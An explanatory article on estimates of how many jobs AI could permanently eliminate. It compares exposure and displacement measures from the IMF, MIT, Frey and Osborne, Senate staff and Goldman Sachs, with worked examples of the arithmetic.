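# How many jobs AI could permanently eliminate, and how soon: the main estimates examined

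## What counts as a job permanently eliminated

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work once thought to need human perception, language or judgment. Since chatbots such as ChatGPT came into general use at the end of 2022, economists, banks, international bodies and AI companies have published estimates of how many jobs it will eliminate. The estimates range from a few percent of work over a decade to nearly all of it. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how quickly the technology will improve and how quickly employers will adopt it. They also differ because they measure different things, with some covering tasks that AI could do and others covering people who end up without work. Most of the detailed estimates are for the United States, as are the figures below unless otherwise stated.

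### Five quantities that headlines confuse

*Exposure* is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. A bookkeeper whose employer has never bought an AI tool is as exposed as one whose employer has. Exposure also includes tasks that AI would only speed up, which does not in itself eliminate the job. For example, *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), an overview for the Carnegie Endowment, cites an estimate that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46 percent of workers with the help of software built around it.

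*Displacement* is the loss of a job because AI does its work, whether or not the worker finds another. *Net job loss* is the number of jobs displaced minus the number created over the same period. If a country loses 500,000 jobs to AI and gains 450,000 new ones, displacement is 500,000 and net job loss is 50,000. Either figure can fairly be called the number of jobs AI eliminated.

The remaining two quantities describe people. The *unemployment rate* is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job. The *participation rate* is the share of all adults who are working or looking for work. In the official table for March 2026, which Class Weekly (2026) reproduces, the US adult population was 274.9 million. Of these, 170.1 million were in the labour force, including 162.8 million who had jobs and 7.2 million who were looking for work. That gives an unemployment rate of 4.3 percent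 and a participation rate of 61.9 percent.

People who lose a job and give up looking drop out of the unemployment rate and lower the participation rate instead. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the number of Americans with jobs fell by about 660,000, but the number of unemployed rose by only about 107,000. In November 2026, US payrolls shrank by 6,000, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4 percent because the labour force lost 178,000 people, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). In the same article, the economist Dean Baker cautioned against reading one month alone, and said that with almost no net immigration the country needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. These totals don't link the changes to AI, but relying on the unemployment rate alone could miss a good deal of job loss, whatever its cause.

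### Two meanings of "permanent"

"Permanent job loss" can mean that a position is never refilled. If an insurer replaces a retiring clerk with software, it has permanently eliminated a job without dismissing anyone. The term can also mean a lasting fall in the number of people employed across the economy.

Positions often disappear permanently without any lasting fall in employment. Candelon, Zuluaga Martínez and Cavin (2025), in *How many jobs will AI eliminate?*, note that the United States had 2.7 times as many jobs in 2024 as in 1964, after sixty years of computerisation. They quote a government commission from the 1960s, which concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, but not work". Economists dispute whether that would still hold if machines could do all work. The number of jobs can also mislead when the population grows, because it can hold steady while the share of adults with a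 job falls. The US share was 59.2 percent in March 2026, down from 59.9 percent a year earlier, but an ageing population lowers it even without technological change.

Any forecast also needs to be compared with ordinary turnover. In 2025 employers made 63.0 million hires, and 62.8 million people left or lost a job, including 38.0 million who quit and 21.2 million who were laid off or discharged, according to investingLive's list of totals from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Employers refill most of the positions that people quit, so these figures count workers who moved rather than positions that vanished. The pace was much the same in October 2026, for which Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026) reports 5.4 million hires and 5.2 million separations.

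If AI eliminated one million American positions a year, it would add less than 5 percent to annual layoffs of 21.2 million, and the increase would be hard to detect. But hires exceeded departures by only about 0.2 million in 2025, so losing a million positions, with none created to replace them, would have turned that gain into a loss of about 0.8 million. If everyone affected kept looking for work and found none, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.6 percentage points each year. A forecaster can therefore make the same loss look small by comparing it with total layoffs, or large by comparing it with net job growth.

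### The chain behind most estimates

Most estimates begin with a list of tasks, usually from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks and includes workers' ratings of how important each task is and how often they do it. Researchers judge, task by task, whether AI could do it or speed it up. Candelon and colleagues describe the common method of then finding the occupations that contain such tasks and adding up all the jobs in every occupation that passes some threshold. The choice of threshold matters a great deal, because every job in an occupation that passes is counted in full, even if AI could do or speed up only some of its tasks.

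An occupation's measured exposure also depends on how its tasks are weighted. A widely used method gives full weight to the tasks that O\*NET marks as core to an occupation and half weight to the rest. By that method, 44 percent of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, including writing treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients elsewhere. In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate that such tasks fill only 16 percent of the working day. When they weighted tasks by time, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations were replaced by others, with analytical jobs moving up the ranking and clerical ones moving down. Although their time shares are themselves estimates, built from workers' reports of how often they do a task and a language model's ranking of which tasks take longer, hours are closer to what an employer pays for than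 a count of tasks is.

From the exposed share, an estimate of automated work needs two more terms:

**exposed share of work × share worth automating × share adopted by a given date = share of work automated by that date**

The share worth automating is the part of the exposed work that AI can do more cheaply than people, counting the cost of installing and running it. This share can be low. Candelon and colleagues cite a study by MIT economists of computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. It found that computer vision could automate at least one task in about 36 percent of US private-sector jobs, but that automation made economic sense for only 8 percent of jobs. The share adopted is the part of the work worth automating that employers have handed over to AI by a given date, so an estimate without a date means little.

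A study that stops at exposure in effect sets both later terms to 100 percent, which is why Tawil describes task-based studies as giving an upper bound. That bound applies only to the AI the researchers had in mind. A study of what GPT-4 could do in 2023 doesn't give an upper bound for the models of late 2026. The two terms also move together, since cheaper AI makes more tasks worth automating and gives employers a reason to adopt it sooner.

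The formula does not cover two further steps, from automated tasks to eliminated jobs and from eliminated jobs to people without work, and neither conversion is one for one.

### One occupation of 100,000 people

Suppose 100,000 people work as contract checkers, an invented occupation. They read commercial contracts, flag risky clauses, talk to the client and write a short opinion. All the percentages in this example are invented too.

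| Step | Assumption | Work remaining in the chain, in full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All work in the occupation | None | 100,000 |
| Exposed | AI could do tasks that fill 60 percent of working time | 60,000 |
| Worth automating | AI is cheaper for half of that time | 30,000 |
| Adopted by 2030 | Employers with 40 percent of the staff use it | 12,000 |

A reporter could draw three headlines from this table without inventing anything: all 100,000 jobs are "exposed" if the threshold is half of working time, AI "can do the work of" 60,000 people, and AI will have automated 12 percent of the work by 2030.

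Freeing 12,000 jobs' worth of work eliminates fewer than 12,000 jobs, because each contract checker loses only some of her tasks. At the employers that adopt AI, every checker has 30 percent of her time freed. A firm with ten checkers can handle the same contracts with seven, but a firm with one cannot easily employ seven-tenths of a person and will probably give her other work. If employers turn two-thirds of the freed time into job cuts, 8,000 positions disappear.

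The effect on people then depends on how employers make the cuts. If a tenth of contract checkers quit or retire every year, there are about 10,000 vacancies a year, and over four years employers could eliminate 8,000 positions by leaving some of those vacancies unfilled. These cuts would not appear in layoff statistics, but they would hurt people hoping to enter the occupation. Suppose instead that employers dismiss 8,000 checkers, of whom 5,000 find other work, 1,000 keep searching and 2,000 stop looking. Displacement is 8,000, but unemployment rises by only 1,000, and the labour force shrinks by 2,000. Total employment falls by 3,000, provided that the 5,000 did not take jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people.

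All of this assumes that the number of contracts stays the same, and it may not. If employers made full use of the freed time, 88,000 people could do what took 100,000 before. Checking a contract would then cost less, and if competition led employers to pass the saving on to clients, small businesses that used to sign contracts unread might start paying for a check. If demand rises by 20 percent, the occupation needs 88,000 × 1.2 = 105,600 people, so employment grows even though AI has automated 12 percent of the work. Demand has to rise by about 13.6 percent to keep employment at 100,000. If it rises by only 5 percent, employment falls to 92,400.

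Growth of this kind has happened on a large scale. Candelon and colleagues summarise research by the economist James Bessen on American textiles, steel and car making, where employment grew for decades even though machines cut the labour needed for each unit, because lower prices brought in so many more buyers. Bessen calls the pattern an inverted U because employment rises and eventually falls. Some kinds of work lose jobs without growing first. In Tawil's stylised example, a shop replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one attendant, which eliminates three jobs if demand is fixed. For most office services, nobody knows how strongly demand would respond to a steep fall in price, and exposure studies mostly do not try to estimate it.

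### The IMF's 40 percent and MIT's 11.7 percent

Two of the most quoted figures about AI and jobs measure only the first step toward permanent job elimination, but people have cited both as estimates of jobs permanently eliminated.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) says AI will affect 40 percent of jobs worldwide and 60 percent in advanced economies. The figures come from a staff paper, *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024). *Gen-AI* uses an existing index that compares ten applications of AI with 52 human abilities and weights the overlap by how much each occupation relies on those abilities. It classes an occupation as highly exposed if it scores above the median. Because this measure is purely relative, about half the occupations on the list would count as highly exposed however capable AI was. The share of jobs is 60 percent in advanced economies because many people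 there work in the more exposed half of occupations, which is mostly office and professional work. It is 26 percent in low-income countries, where more people farm or work with their hands.

Cazzaniga and colleagues also split exposed jobs by whether AI seems more likely to help the worker or replace her. Judges and clerks both work with text and are highly exposed. But society is unlikely to let software hand down rulings unsupervised, so AI would probably assist judges, while clerks have no such protection. In the average advanced economy, 27 percent of employment is in exposed jobs where AI seems more likely to help the worker, and 33 percent is in exposed jobs where it seems more likely to replace her. The 33 percent is the closest the paper comes to estimating the number of jobs at risk, but it is not a forecast of losses because the framework leaves out how fast firms adopt AI, what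 it costs them, and any new demand for labour that higher productivity brings.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva described the 60 percent as jobs "either enhanced or eliminated or transformed", as quoted in Arise TV's *Kristalina Georgieva says AI “tsunami” is reshaping the global labour market*. Fortune (2026) reported the same remarks as a potential to "transform or eliminate" 60 percent of jobs, leaving out the enhanced ones. Even sceptics make this kind of mistake. In an article on the weakness of exposure studies, Candelon and colleagues describe Goldman Sachs's 300 million exposed jobs as at risk of being "lost or degraded".

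The 11.7 percent comes from Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *The Iceberg Index*, a project led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They modelled 151 million American workers in 923 occupations, broke these down into more than 32,000 skills, and matched the skills against a catalogue of over 13,000 AI tools. They counted a skill as automatable if a language model could perform the relevant tasks with existing tools. The wages attached to such skills came to 11.7 percent of the total, or about $1.2 trillion a year. Technology occupations, where AI use was already concentrated, accounted for 2.2 percent.

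Chopra and colleagues assume that a skill AI has shown in one setting carries over to others, which they acknowledge may overstate near-term exposure. They also leave out robots, and so most physical work, and count only tools on the market in 2025, which pushes the number down. They write that the index does not predict job losses, adoption timelines or net employment. According to the project's question-and-answer page, MIT's *The Iceberg Index*, a score of 12 percent refers to wage value and is "not 12% of jobs".

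*MIT report* (Smith, 2025), a Fortune article, ran under the headline that AI "can already replace nearly 12% of the U.S. workforce". A reader who applied that share to the 151 million workers in the model would get about 17.7 million people. Smith cautioned that the figure did not predict when jobs would disappear. But the article also said that the researchers had counted only work that AI could do at a competitive cost. They had not compared costs, and MIT lists economic incentives among the things the index leaves out. The article therefore presented a measure of work that AI can do as a measure of work that is worth automating. TechRadar's *More job cuts on the way?* also put job cuts in the headline and the researchers' warning that the index does not predict job losses in the text below.

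## Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, and how it turned out

The best-known estimate of how many jobs machines could take comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), published nine years before ChatGPT was released. *The Future of Employment* put 47 percent of US employment at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Carl Benedikt Frey studies technology and work at the University of Oxford, and Michael Osborne is a machine-learning researcher there. Other researchers soon applied Frey and Osborne's ratings to Germany, Japan, South Africa and 40 developing countries. By August 2019 the paper had more than 4,100 citations, according to Coelli and Borland's *Behind the headline number* (2019).

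Where exposure studies look at a job's separate tasks, Frey and Osborne asked whether machines could do the whole job.

### From 70 labels to 47 percent

Frey and Osborne began by labelling 70 occupations with a group of machine-learning researchers at an Oxford workshop, choosing those they felt most confident about. For each one, they read the job description and task list in O\*NET and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the work, assuming that enough data was available. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do every task, and a 0 if not. Cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals and accountants were among the 37 that got a 1. Surgeons, lawyers, clergy and waiters got a 0.

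To extend the labels to other occupations, Frey and Osborne picked nine O\*NET features to represent three obstacles to automation. They measured perception and manipulation by finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often a job involves cramped spaces or awkward positions; creativity by originality and knowledge of the fine arts; and social intelligence by social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others. O\*NET scores most of these by level. On its manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is low and open-heart surgery is high.

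They then trained a classifier, which is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Theirs used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives similar scores to occupations with similar features, without assuming that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount. A standard formula converts an occupation's score, *f*, into a probability:

**probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))**

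A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, 2 gives 88 percent and −2 gives 12 percent. The results for 702 occupations ranged from 0.28 percent for recreational therapists to 99 percent for telemarketers. Frey and Osborne allowed for errors in their own labels, so a result could contradict a label. For example, the group had labelled waiters 0, or not automatable, but their result was 94 percent.

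To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this with a hundred random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the first higher about 89 percent of the time. So the labels followed a consistent pattern in the nine features. The test could not show that the labels were right, because it compared the classifier's predictions only with other labels from the same group.

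In the last step, Frey and Osborne applied a cut-off, counting every job in occupations at 70 percent or above as high risk. This gave 47 percent of the 138.4 million jobs they covered, or about 65 million. The total included all carpenters, at 72 percent, but no maids or housekeeping cleaners, at 69 percent. Coelli and Borland found that the high-risk share rises to 64 percent with a cut-off of 50 percent and falls to 31 percent with a cut-off of 90 percent.

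### What the probability means

The probability estimates how likely it is that machines could take over an occupation completely. Accountants and auditors scored 94 percent, which does not mean that 94 percent of them will lose their jobs, or that software can do 94 percent of their tasks. The probability also has no date. Frey and Osborne estimated only exposure, the first link in the chain from exposure to job loss. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance.

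Still, the paper gave readers some reason to treat it as a forecast. Frey and Osborne suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with the highest-rated occupations automated "relatively soon". They also expected two waves of automation with a plateau between them, because most occupations scored either very high or very low. Coelli and Borland think the scarcity of middling scores is more likely a by-product of the method, since a formula of this kind, trained on labels split almost evenly between 0 and 1, tends to push results towards the extremes.

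Coelli and Borland question the labels. They find it hard to see how the group judged all of accountants' work automatable in 2013, because that work includes interviewing staff, interpreting a company's results and designing its reporting systems. They also object to the assumption that the data would be available, because gathering information is a large part of many professional jobs. Of the 13 non-routine cognitive occupations labelled automatable, 12 scored average or above on getting information.

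Frey and Osborne treated dexterity as an obstacle to automation, but they found that occupations needing more of it tended to get higher probabilities of automation. The likely reason is that jobs requiring skilled hands usually require less originality and persuasion, and low scores on those features raised the probability. As a result, much manual work looked easier to automate than their own account of robotics implied.

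### Why 47 became 9, and then 14

The main objection to the study was that jobs are made up of many tasks, which may differ considerably between people with the same job title. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) recalculated the risk using a survey of what individual workers did, covering 21 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They estimated that 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk, using the same 70 percent cut-off. The average across the 21 countries was also 9 percent, with national figures from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria.

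Arntz and colleagues reached 9 percent instead of 47 without making any new judgments about what machines could do, so the lower figure is not evidence that machines were much less capable than Frey and Osborne had supposed. They attached Frey and Osborne's probabilities to American workers in the survey and estimated how these varied with workers' tasks, education, income, sex and other characteristics. The survey recorded only broad occupational groups, so each worker started with several possible probabilities. A statistical procedure repeatedly gave more weight to the ones that best fitted the worker's answers. Arntz and colleagues then used the fitted relationship to predict a probability for every worker, first in the United States and then in other countries.

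The predictions clustered in the middle, whereas Frey and Osborne had given most jobs a probability of automation near 0 or near 100 percent. As a result, few workers remained above 70 percent.

Arntz and colleagues attribute the fall to differences between workers in the same occupation. The Oxford study gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but only 24 percent of them do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, rated at 92 percent, the share is 4 percent. Coelli and Borland doubt that such differences explain much of the fall. They attribute most of it to the survey, which sorted workers into just 39 occupational groups and covered a limited set of tasks, so it could not separate risky occupations from safe ones in the same group.

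Suppose a group contains two occupations of equal size, one with a 95 percent probability of automation and the other with 15 percent, and the survey answers do not distinguish between them. The best prediction for every worker is then 55 percent. The average risk is unchanged, but the share of workers above the cut-off falls from half to zero.

Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, repeated the exercise for 32 countries with finer occupational groups and with task measures closer to Frey and Osborne's three obstacles. They arrived at 14 percent, which IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) equates to 66 million workers. A further 32 percent of jobs had a risk between 50 and 70 percent. If the cut-off were 50 percent, the headline figure would be 46 percent, almost the number that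 the study was widely taken to have refuted. (The Oxford figure would rise too, to 64 percent, so the two methods still disagree.)

All three figures rest on the same 70 labels from 2013 and on a cut-off that nobody has derived from evidence, so none of them is a measurement.

The objection about tasks is stronger than the 9 percent estimate that made it famous. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite the research that introduced the task-based approach, in which David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found that American work shifted away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998, mostly within occupations. Computers changed what people in a given occupation did, and much less of the shift came from people moving between occupations. A method that marks each occupation as lost or safe cannot represent this change.

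### The authors' reply and reassessment

Frey and Osborne answered their critics in *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018). They wrote that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and that 47 percent was not an outlandish figure for what a technology might eventually reach. In 1900 more than 40 percent of American workers were in agriculture, compared with less than 2 percent now.

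Osborne and Frey had a good point against the 9 percent estimate. Arntz and colleagues had included personal characteristics in their model, so a female taxi driver with a PhD came out as less replaceable than a man who had driven a taxi for decades, even though a self-driving car would replace either of them. Osborne and Frey thought Nedelkoska and Quintini might have reached a higher figure because they left such variables out.

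Osborne and Frey also doubted that work varies much from one cashier or truck driver to another. Where it does vary, they argued, employers will simplify the work to suit the machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different jobs depending on soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries ended up with tractors. This is a fair reply over several decades but a weaker one over a decade or two, because reorganising work around a machine takes time and money.

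Frey and Osborne cited Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters that had opened in 2016, as proof that the classifier could beat the experts. The chain shows that a restaurant can run without waiters, but one example is little evidence of how many restaurants will do so.

By 2023 large language models could write fluent text, and Frey and Osborne revisited their argument in a paper for the *Brown Journal of World Affairs*. They concluded that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, had widened the scope of automation. In a summary from the Oxford Martin School, Frey gives a rule of thumb: if people can do a task remotely, AI can potentially automate it. Face-to-face contact and long-standing relationships would gain in value. Frey and Osborne expected companies to keep a person checking the output because the models produced false information. They also expected companies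 to use the models first where mistakes had minor consequences, as in customer service.

Frey and Osborne did not give a new percentage. They kept the three obstacles of 2013, which they expected to hold "for the foreseeable future" unless there were major breakthroughs. On creativity, Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs". In a separate article for the University of Oxford, the two wrote that many jobs would be automated, but not because of generative AI. These judgments were about models of GPT-4's generation and are much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

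### The first decade

Coelli and Borland compared the ratings with changes in American employment between 2013 and 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4 percent in occupations rated high-risk and by about 10.9 percent in all others. Slower growth in high-risk occupations is consistent with Frey and Osborne's argument, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

Using the full range of probabilities instead of a single cut-off gives a clearer relationship. Moving from a probability of 0 to 100 percent was associated with about 6.6 percentage points less growth over the five years. But most of that difference disappeared when Coelli and Borland grouped occupations by an older scheme, based only on whether work is routine and whether it is mental or manual. Routine office and sales occupations grew by about 1 percent, while the other three groups grew by 11 to 12 percent. The Oxford ratings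 did not reliably explain any differences in growth beyond those the older scheme already captured.

Estimates for individual occupations could be badly wrong. Frey and Osborne gave personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people, a 74 percent probability of automation, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

Employment growth is an imperfect test, because an occupation can be automatable and still grow if demand is strong or machines are expensive. Five years is also a short time to test a claim about two decades. Over the longer period, total employment at least rules out the most alarming reading, that 65 million jobs were lost without replacement. Frey and Osborne's data imply about 143 million American jobs in 2010, and 162.8 million people were employed in March 2026. The two counts cover slightly different things, but that mismatch is far too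 small to affect the conclusion.

The ratings were less accurate about the order in which AI would reach different kinds of work. Frey and Osborne expected automation to mainly affect low-paid, less-educated workers. They put transport, production and office support in the first wave and creative and scientific work in the last.

| Occupation | Probability of automation in the 2013 study |
|---|---|
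| Writers and authors | 3.8% |
| Software developers, applications | 4.2% |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% |
| Construction labourers | 88% |
| Roofers | 90% |
| Restaurant cooks | 96% |
| Data entry keyers | 99% |

The AI that spread after 2022 can produce text, code and images, which is the work of the occupations at the top of the table, but it cannot lay a roof. Chopra and colleagues noted that by 2025 its use was concentrated in technology occupations. Frey and Osborne were right about clerks, whose work is both routine and done on a screen. They were wrong about jobs with only one of these traits, rating repetitive physical jobs as near-certain to disappear and creative desk jobs as nearly safe.

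Frey and Osborne came close to foreseeing this for programmers. Elsewhere in the paper they wrote that software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable", citing the prospect of programs that learn to write code from a description. But their classifier used only the nine features, so it could not account for that prospect.

### Radiologists

Frey and Osborne gave physicians and surgeons, a category that includes radiologists, a 0.4 percent probability of automation. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years. In 2025 American hospitals still had a shortage of radiologists.

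Hinton was talking about reading scans, which is one part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also advise other doctors on which scan a patient needs, discuss difficult cases and carry out procedures such as biopsies. Software that reads images faster frees time for this other work, and it can also lead doctors to order more scans by making them cheaper. An accurate forecast about image recognition could therefore have been a poor guide to how many radiologists hospitals would need.

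### The Senate staff's 100 million

In October 2025 the minority staff of the US Senate committee on health, education and labour published a far larger estimate, that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. That is about 60 percent of the number of people in work. The staff reached this figure by asking ChatGPT to rate occupations.

This resembles the Oxford workshop with a chatbot in place of the researchers, and the same objection about tasks applies. An occupation's rating does not show which hours of the working day a machine would take over, or whether the remaining tasks would still need a person. The staff also set a firm date, which Frey and Osborne had avoided, but a judgment about what AI can do does not establish what it will cost or how quickly employers will adopt it.

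A language model used as the judge can also be unreliable. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked a model directly how long work tasks take, its estimates were inconsistent, so they had it only rank tasks by length. They then checked the results against information from workers in several occupations. Predicting how many jobs an occupation will lose in ten years is much harder than estimating how long a task takes, and the prediction can't be checked by asking workers.

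## Goldman Sachs: from 300 million jobs exposed to 9 percent of workers displaced

Frey and Osborne estimated only what machines could do. Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs started with the same kind of estimate in 2023, but have since also estimated how many people will lose their jobs. They have published this job-loss estimate several times, with enough of the calculation to show which part changed.

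| Published | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 300 million full-time jobs worldwide | Exposure |
| August 2025 | 6–7% of US workers (range 3–14%) | Displacement |
| June 2026 | About 9% of US workers, or 15 million over ten years | Displacement |
| October 2026 | Up to 9% of workers, plus a 3% drag on employment | Displacement, plus slower hiring |

### How the bank counted 300 million jobs

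The 300 million figure comes from *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), by Jan Hatzius, Joseph Briggs and colleagues. Hatzius is the bank's chief economist. Briggs co-leads its global economics team and has led most of the later work on displacement.

Goldman Sachs's economists used O\*NET, which sorts work into 39 general activities and rates the difficulty of each from 1 to 7. They judged that generative AI could take over 13 of the 39, such as analysing data, scheduling and paperwork, up to a difficulty of 4. In data analysis, working out the interest cost of financing a new building is rated 4. Analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital is rated 6, which they assumed was too hard for AI. They gave more weight to important and complex activities, and assumed that AI could not automate occupations with a lot of outdoor or physical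 work.

Using this method, Hatzius and colleagues estimated that AI could do 25 percent of American work. The share was 46 percent in office and administrative jobs and 44 percent in legal ones, but only 6 percent in construction and 4 percent in maintenance and repair. Their estimate for Europe was similar. For the rest of the world, they adjusted for each country's mix of industries and assumed no effect on farming in emerging economies. They estimated that AI could do 18 percent of work globally, the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs.

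The 300 million total counts the equivalent of full jobs, so if AI could do 46 percent of the work of 100 clerks, they add 46 jobs to it, even if their employer never dismisses any of them. Hatzius and colleagues wrote that AI was more likely to help than replace workers in most jobs, because most were only partly exposed. They also left the results out of the bank's own economic forecasts because they thought AI's abilities and the pace of adoption were too uncertain.

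Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), published in March, still put the automatable share of US work hours at 25 percent, although models of late 2026 can do many tasks harder than level 4. The bank's 2023 scenarios suggest that raising the difficulty limit would have made little difference. The share rose only to 27 percent when the bank assumed much more powerful AI, but to 35 percent when it assumed AI could work with robots on physical tasks. The estimate therefore depends far more on which kinds of work the bank excluded than on how capable it assumed AI would be at the rest.

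### The 7 percent that was there from the start

The 2023 paper also gave a displacement figure, which got much less attention. For illustration, Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where at least half the weighted tasks were exposed, and help those in jobs where 10 to 49 percent were. On that assumption, AI would replace 7 percent of US employment, help 63 percent and leave 30 percent unaffected. They used the 7 percent to estimate that AI would raise annual productivity growth (growth in output per hour of work) by about 1.5 percentage points for ten years. That adds up to roughly the 15 percent gain the bank still assumes.

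In August 2025 Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong looked at displacement more closely, examining more than 800 occupations, according to Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025). They considered how repetitive the tasks were, how serious an error would be, how closely tasks depended on one another, and how valuable the exposed tasks were compared with the wage. They found that programmers, accountants, legal and administrative assistants and customer service representatives were among the most at risk, while air traffic controllers, chief executives, radiologists and clergy were among the safest.

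Goldman Sachs's central estimate was that AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of US workers once employers had widely adopted it, with a range of 3 to 14 percent under other assumptions. If employers everywhere used AI only in the ways people were already using it in 2025, 2.5 percent of employment would be at risk.

The agreement with the 2023 figure is weaker confirmation than it looks. Briggs said on Goldman Sachs' podcast *AI Exchanges* (2025), recorded two weeks before the bank published the estimate, that its productivity forecasts had "always assumed a 6-7% displacement rate". Briggs had rechecked that assumption and found it "broadly in the ballpark".

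### Why 6 or 7 became 9

By January 2026 Briggs and Dong were explaining the same figure with a shorter calculation, which Edwards (2026), in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*, quotes. They took the 15 percent productivity gain and applied the historical relationship between such gains and job loss:

**productivity gain × share of workers displaced per point of productivity = share of workers displaced**

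An estimate of 6.5 percent, the middle of Goldman's range, implies that each percentage point of productivity gain displaces about 0.43 percent of workers (15 × 0.43 ≈ 6.5). On a Goldman Sachs podcast in June 2026, Briggs used the same 15 percent productivity gain and the same kind of historical relationship but arrived at 9 percent, which raises the ratio to 0.6.

Briggs did not explain the change on the podcast. The likely reason is in a note Briggs published on 22 October 2026. *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, by Zhao (赵), describes the note in detail in Chinese. In the historical data, each 1 percent gain in productivity from technology temporarily raised the unemployment rate by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. But unemployment understates displacement, because some people who lose a job quickly find another and some stop looking.

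Briggs therefore also measured how many people left their jobs and how many employers hired. Each 1 percent gain in productivity raised total separations, which include quits as well as dismissals, by 0.5 to 0.6 points and lowered hiring by about 0.2 points. Multiplying by 15 gives 7.5 to 9 percent displaced, which is why the October figure is "up to" 9 percent, and a further 3 percent drag from slower hiring. The Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* had already attributed the June estimate to a revised method that counted more than the unemployed.

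So the increase seems to come from counting a broader group of affected people, not from a new judgment about how capable AI is or how fast it is spreading. It is also small compared with the uncertainty the bank had already acknowledged, since 9 percent is well within its range of 3 to 14 percent.

Separations include people who quit, so some of the 9 percent may have left by choice or for other reasons unrelated to AI. The calculation is also partly circular, because the 2023 productivity estimate assumed that AI would displace 7 percent of workers, and the bank now uses the productivity gain to estimate displacement. This is a smaller problem than it might be, because Hatzius and colleagues still estimated a productivity gain of 1.2 points a year when they assumed no displacement. That gives 12 percent over ten years, which, multiplied by 0.6, implies that about 7 percent of workers would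 be displaced.

The 9 percent displacement and the 3 percent drag are both totals of disruption over the whole transition, before counting the jobs that displaced workers later find. Together they therefore don't imply a permanent 12 percent fall in employment.

### Fifteen million over five, ten or twenty years

If 15 million workers were displaced evenly over ten years, 125,000 would be displaced each month. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026. AI would add about 8 percent to that number if every displaced worker were laid off in addition to those 1.6 million. The table shows how this percentage changes with the speed of adoption.

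| Length of transition | Workers displaced per month | Compared with layoffs in September 2026 | Approximate rise in the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 250,000 | 16% | 0.9–1.2 points |
| 10 years | 125,000 | 8% | 0.45–0.6 points |
| 20 years | 62,500 | 4% | 0.2–0.3 points |

The last column shows the 15 percent productivity gain divided by the number of years, then multiplied by the historical 0.3 to 0.4 points of unemployment for each point of gain. The calculation uses one year's gain at a time because each gain's effect on unemployment fades after about two years. The bank expects 15 million people to lose their jobs but unemployment to rise only slightly, because most of those displaced early would have found work or stopped looking before the later ones lost their jobs.

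Briggs and Dong's scenarios from January 2026 are close to these figures. *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that in these scenarios unemployment rises by a little over half a percentage point at its peak if adoption takes about a decade. The rise is 1.2 points if adoption is faster or AI displaces more workers than past technologies did, and 2.4 points, or about four million people, if both happen. In July 2025 Briggs described an even faster case, in which displacing 7 percent of workers within one to three years would raise unemployment by 2 to 2.5 points and seriously damage spending and output.

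The start of the ten years is less clear. In 2023 Hatzius and colleagues counted them from the point when about half of businesses would have adopted generative AI, a level of adoption that the electric motor and the personal computer took about 20 years to reach. According to Zhao, Briggs put the share of US establishments using AI in at least some routine work at 23 percent in October 2026, so by the 2023 definition the decade has not started. But in the bank's March 2026 article, the ten years are the time firms need to adopt AI widely, which suggests that the decade has already begun. The bank has therefore not clearly said that "over a decade" means "by 2036".

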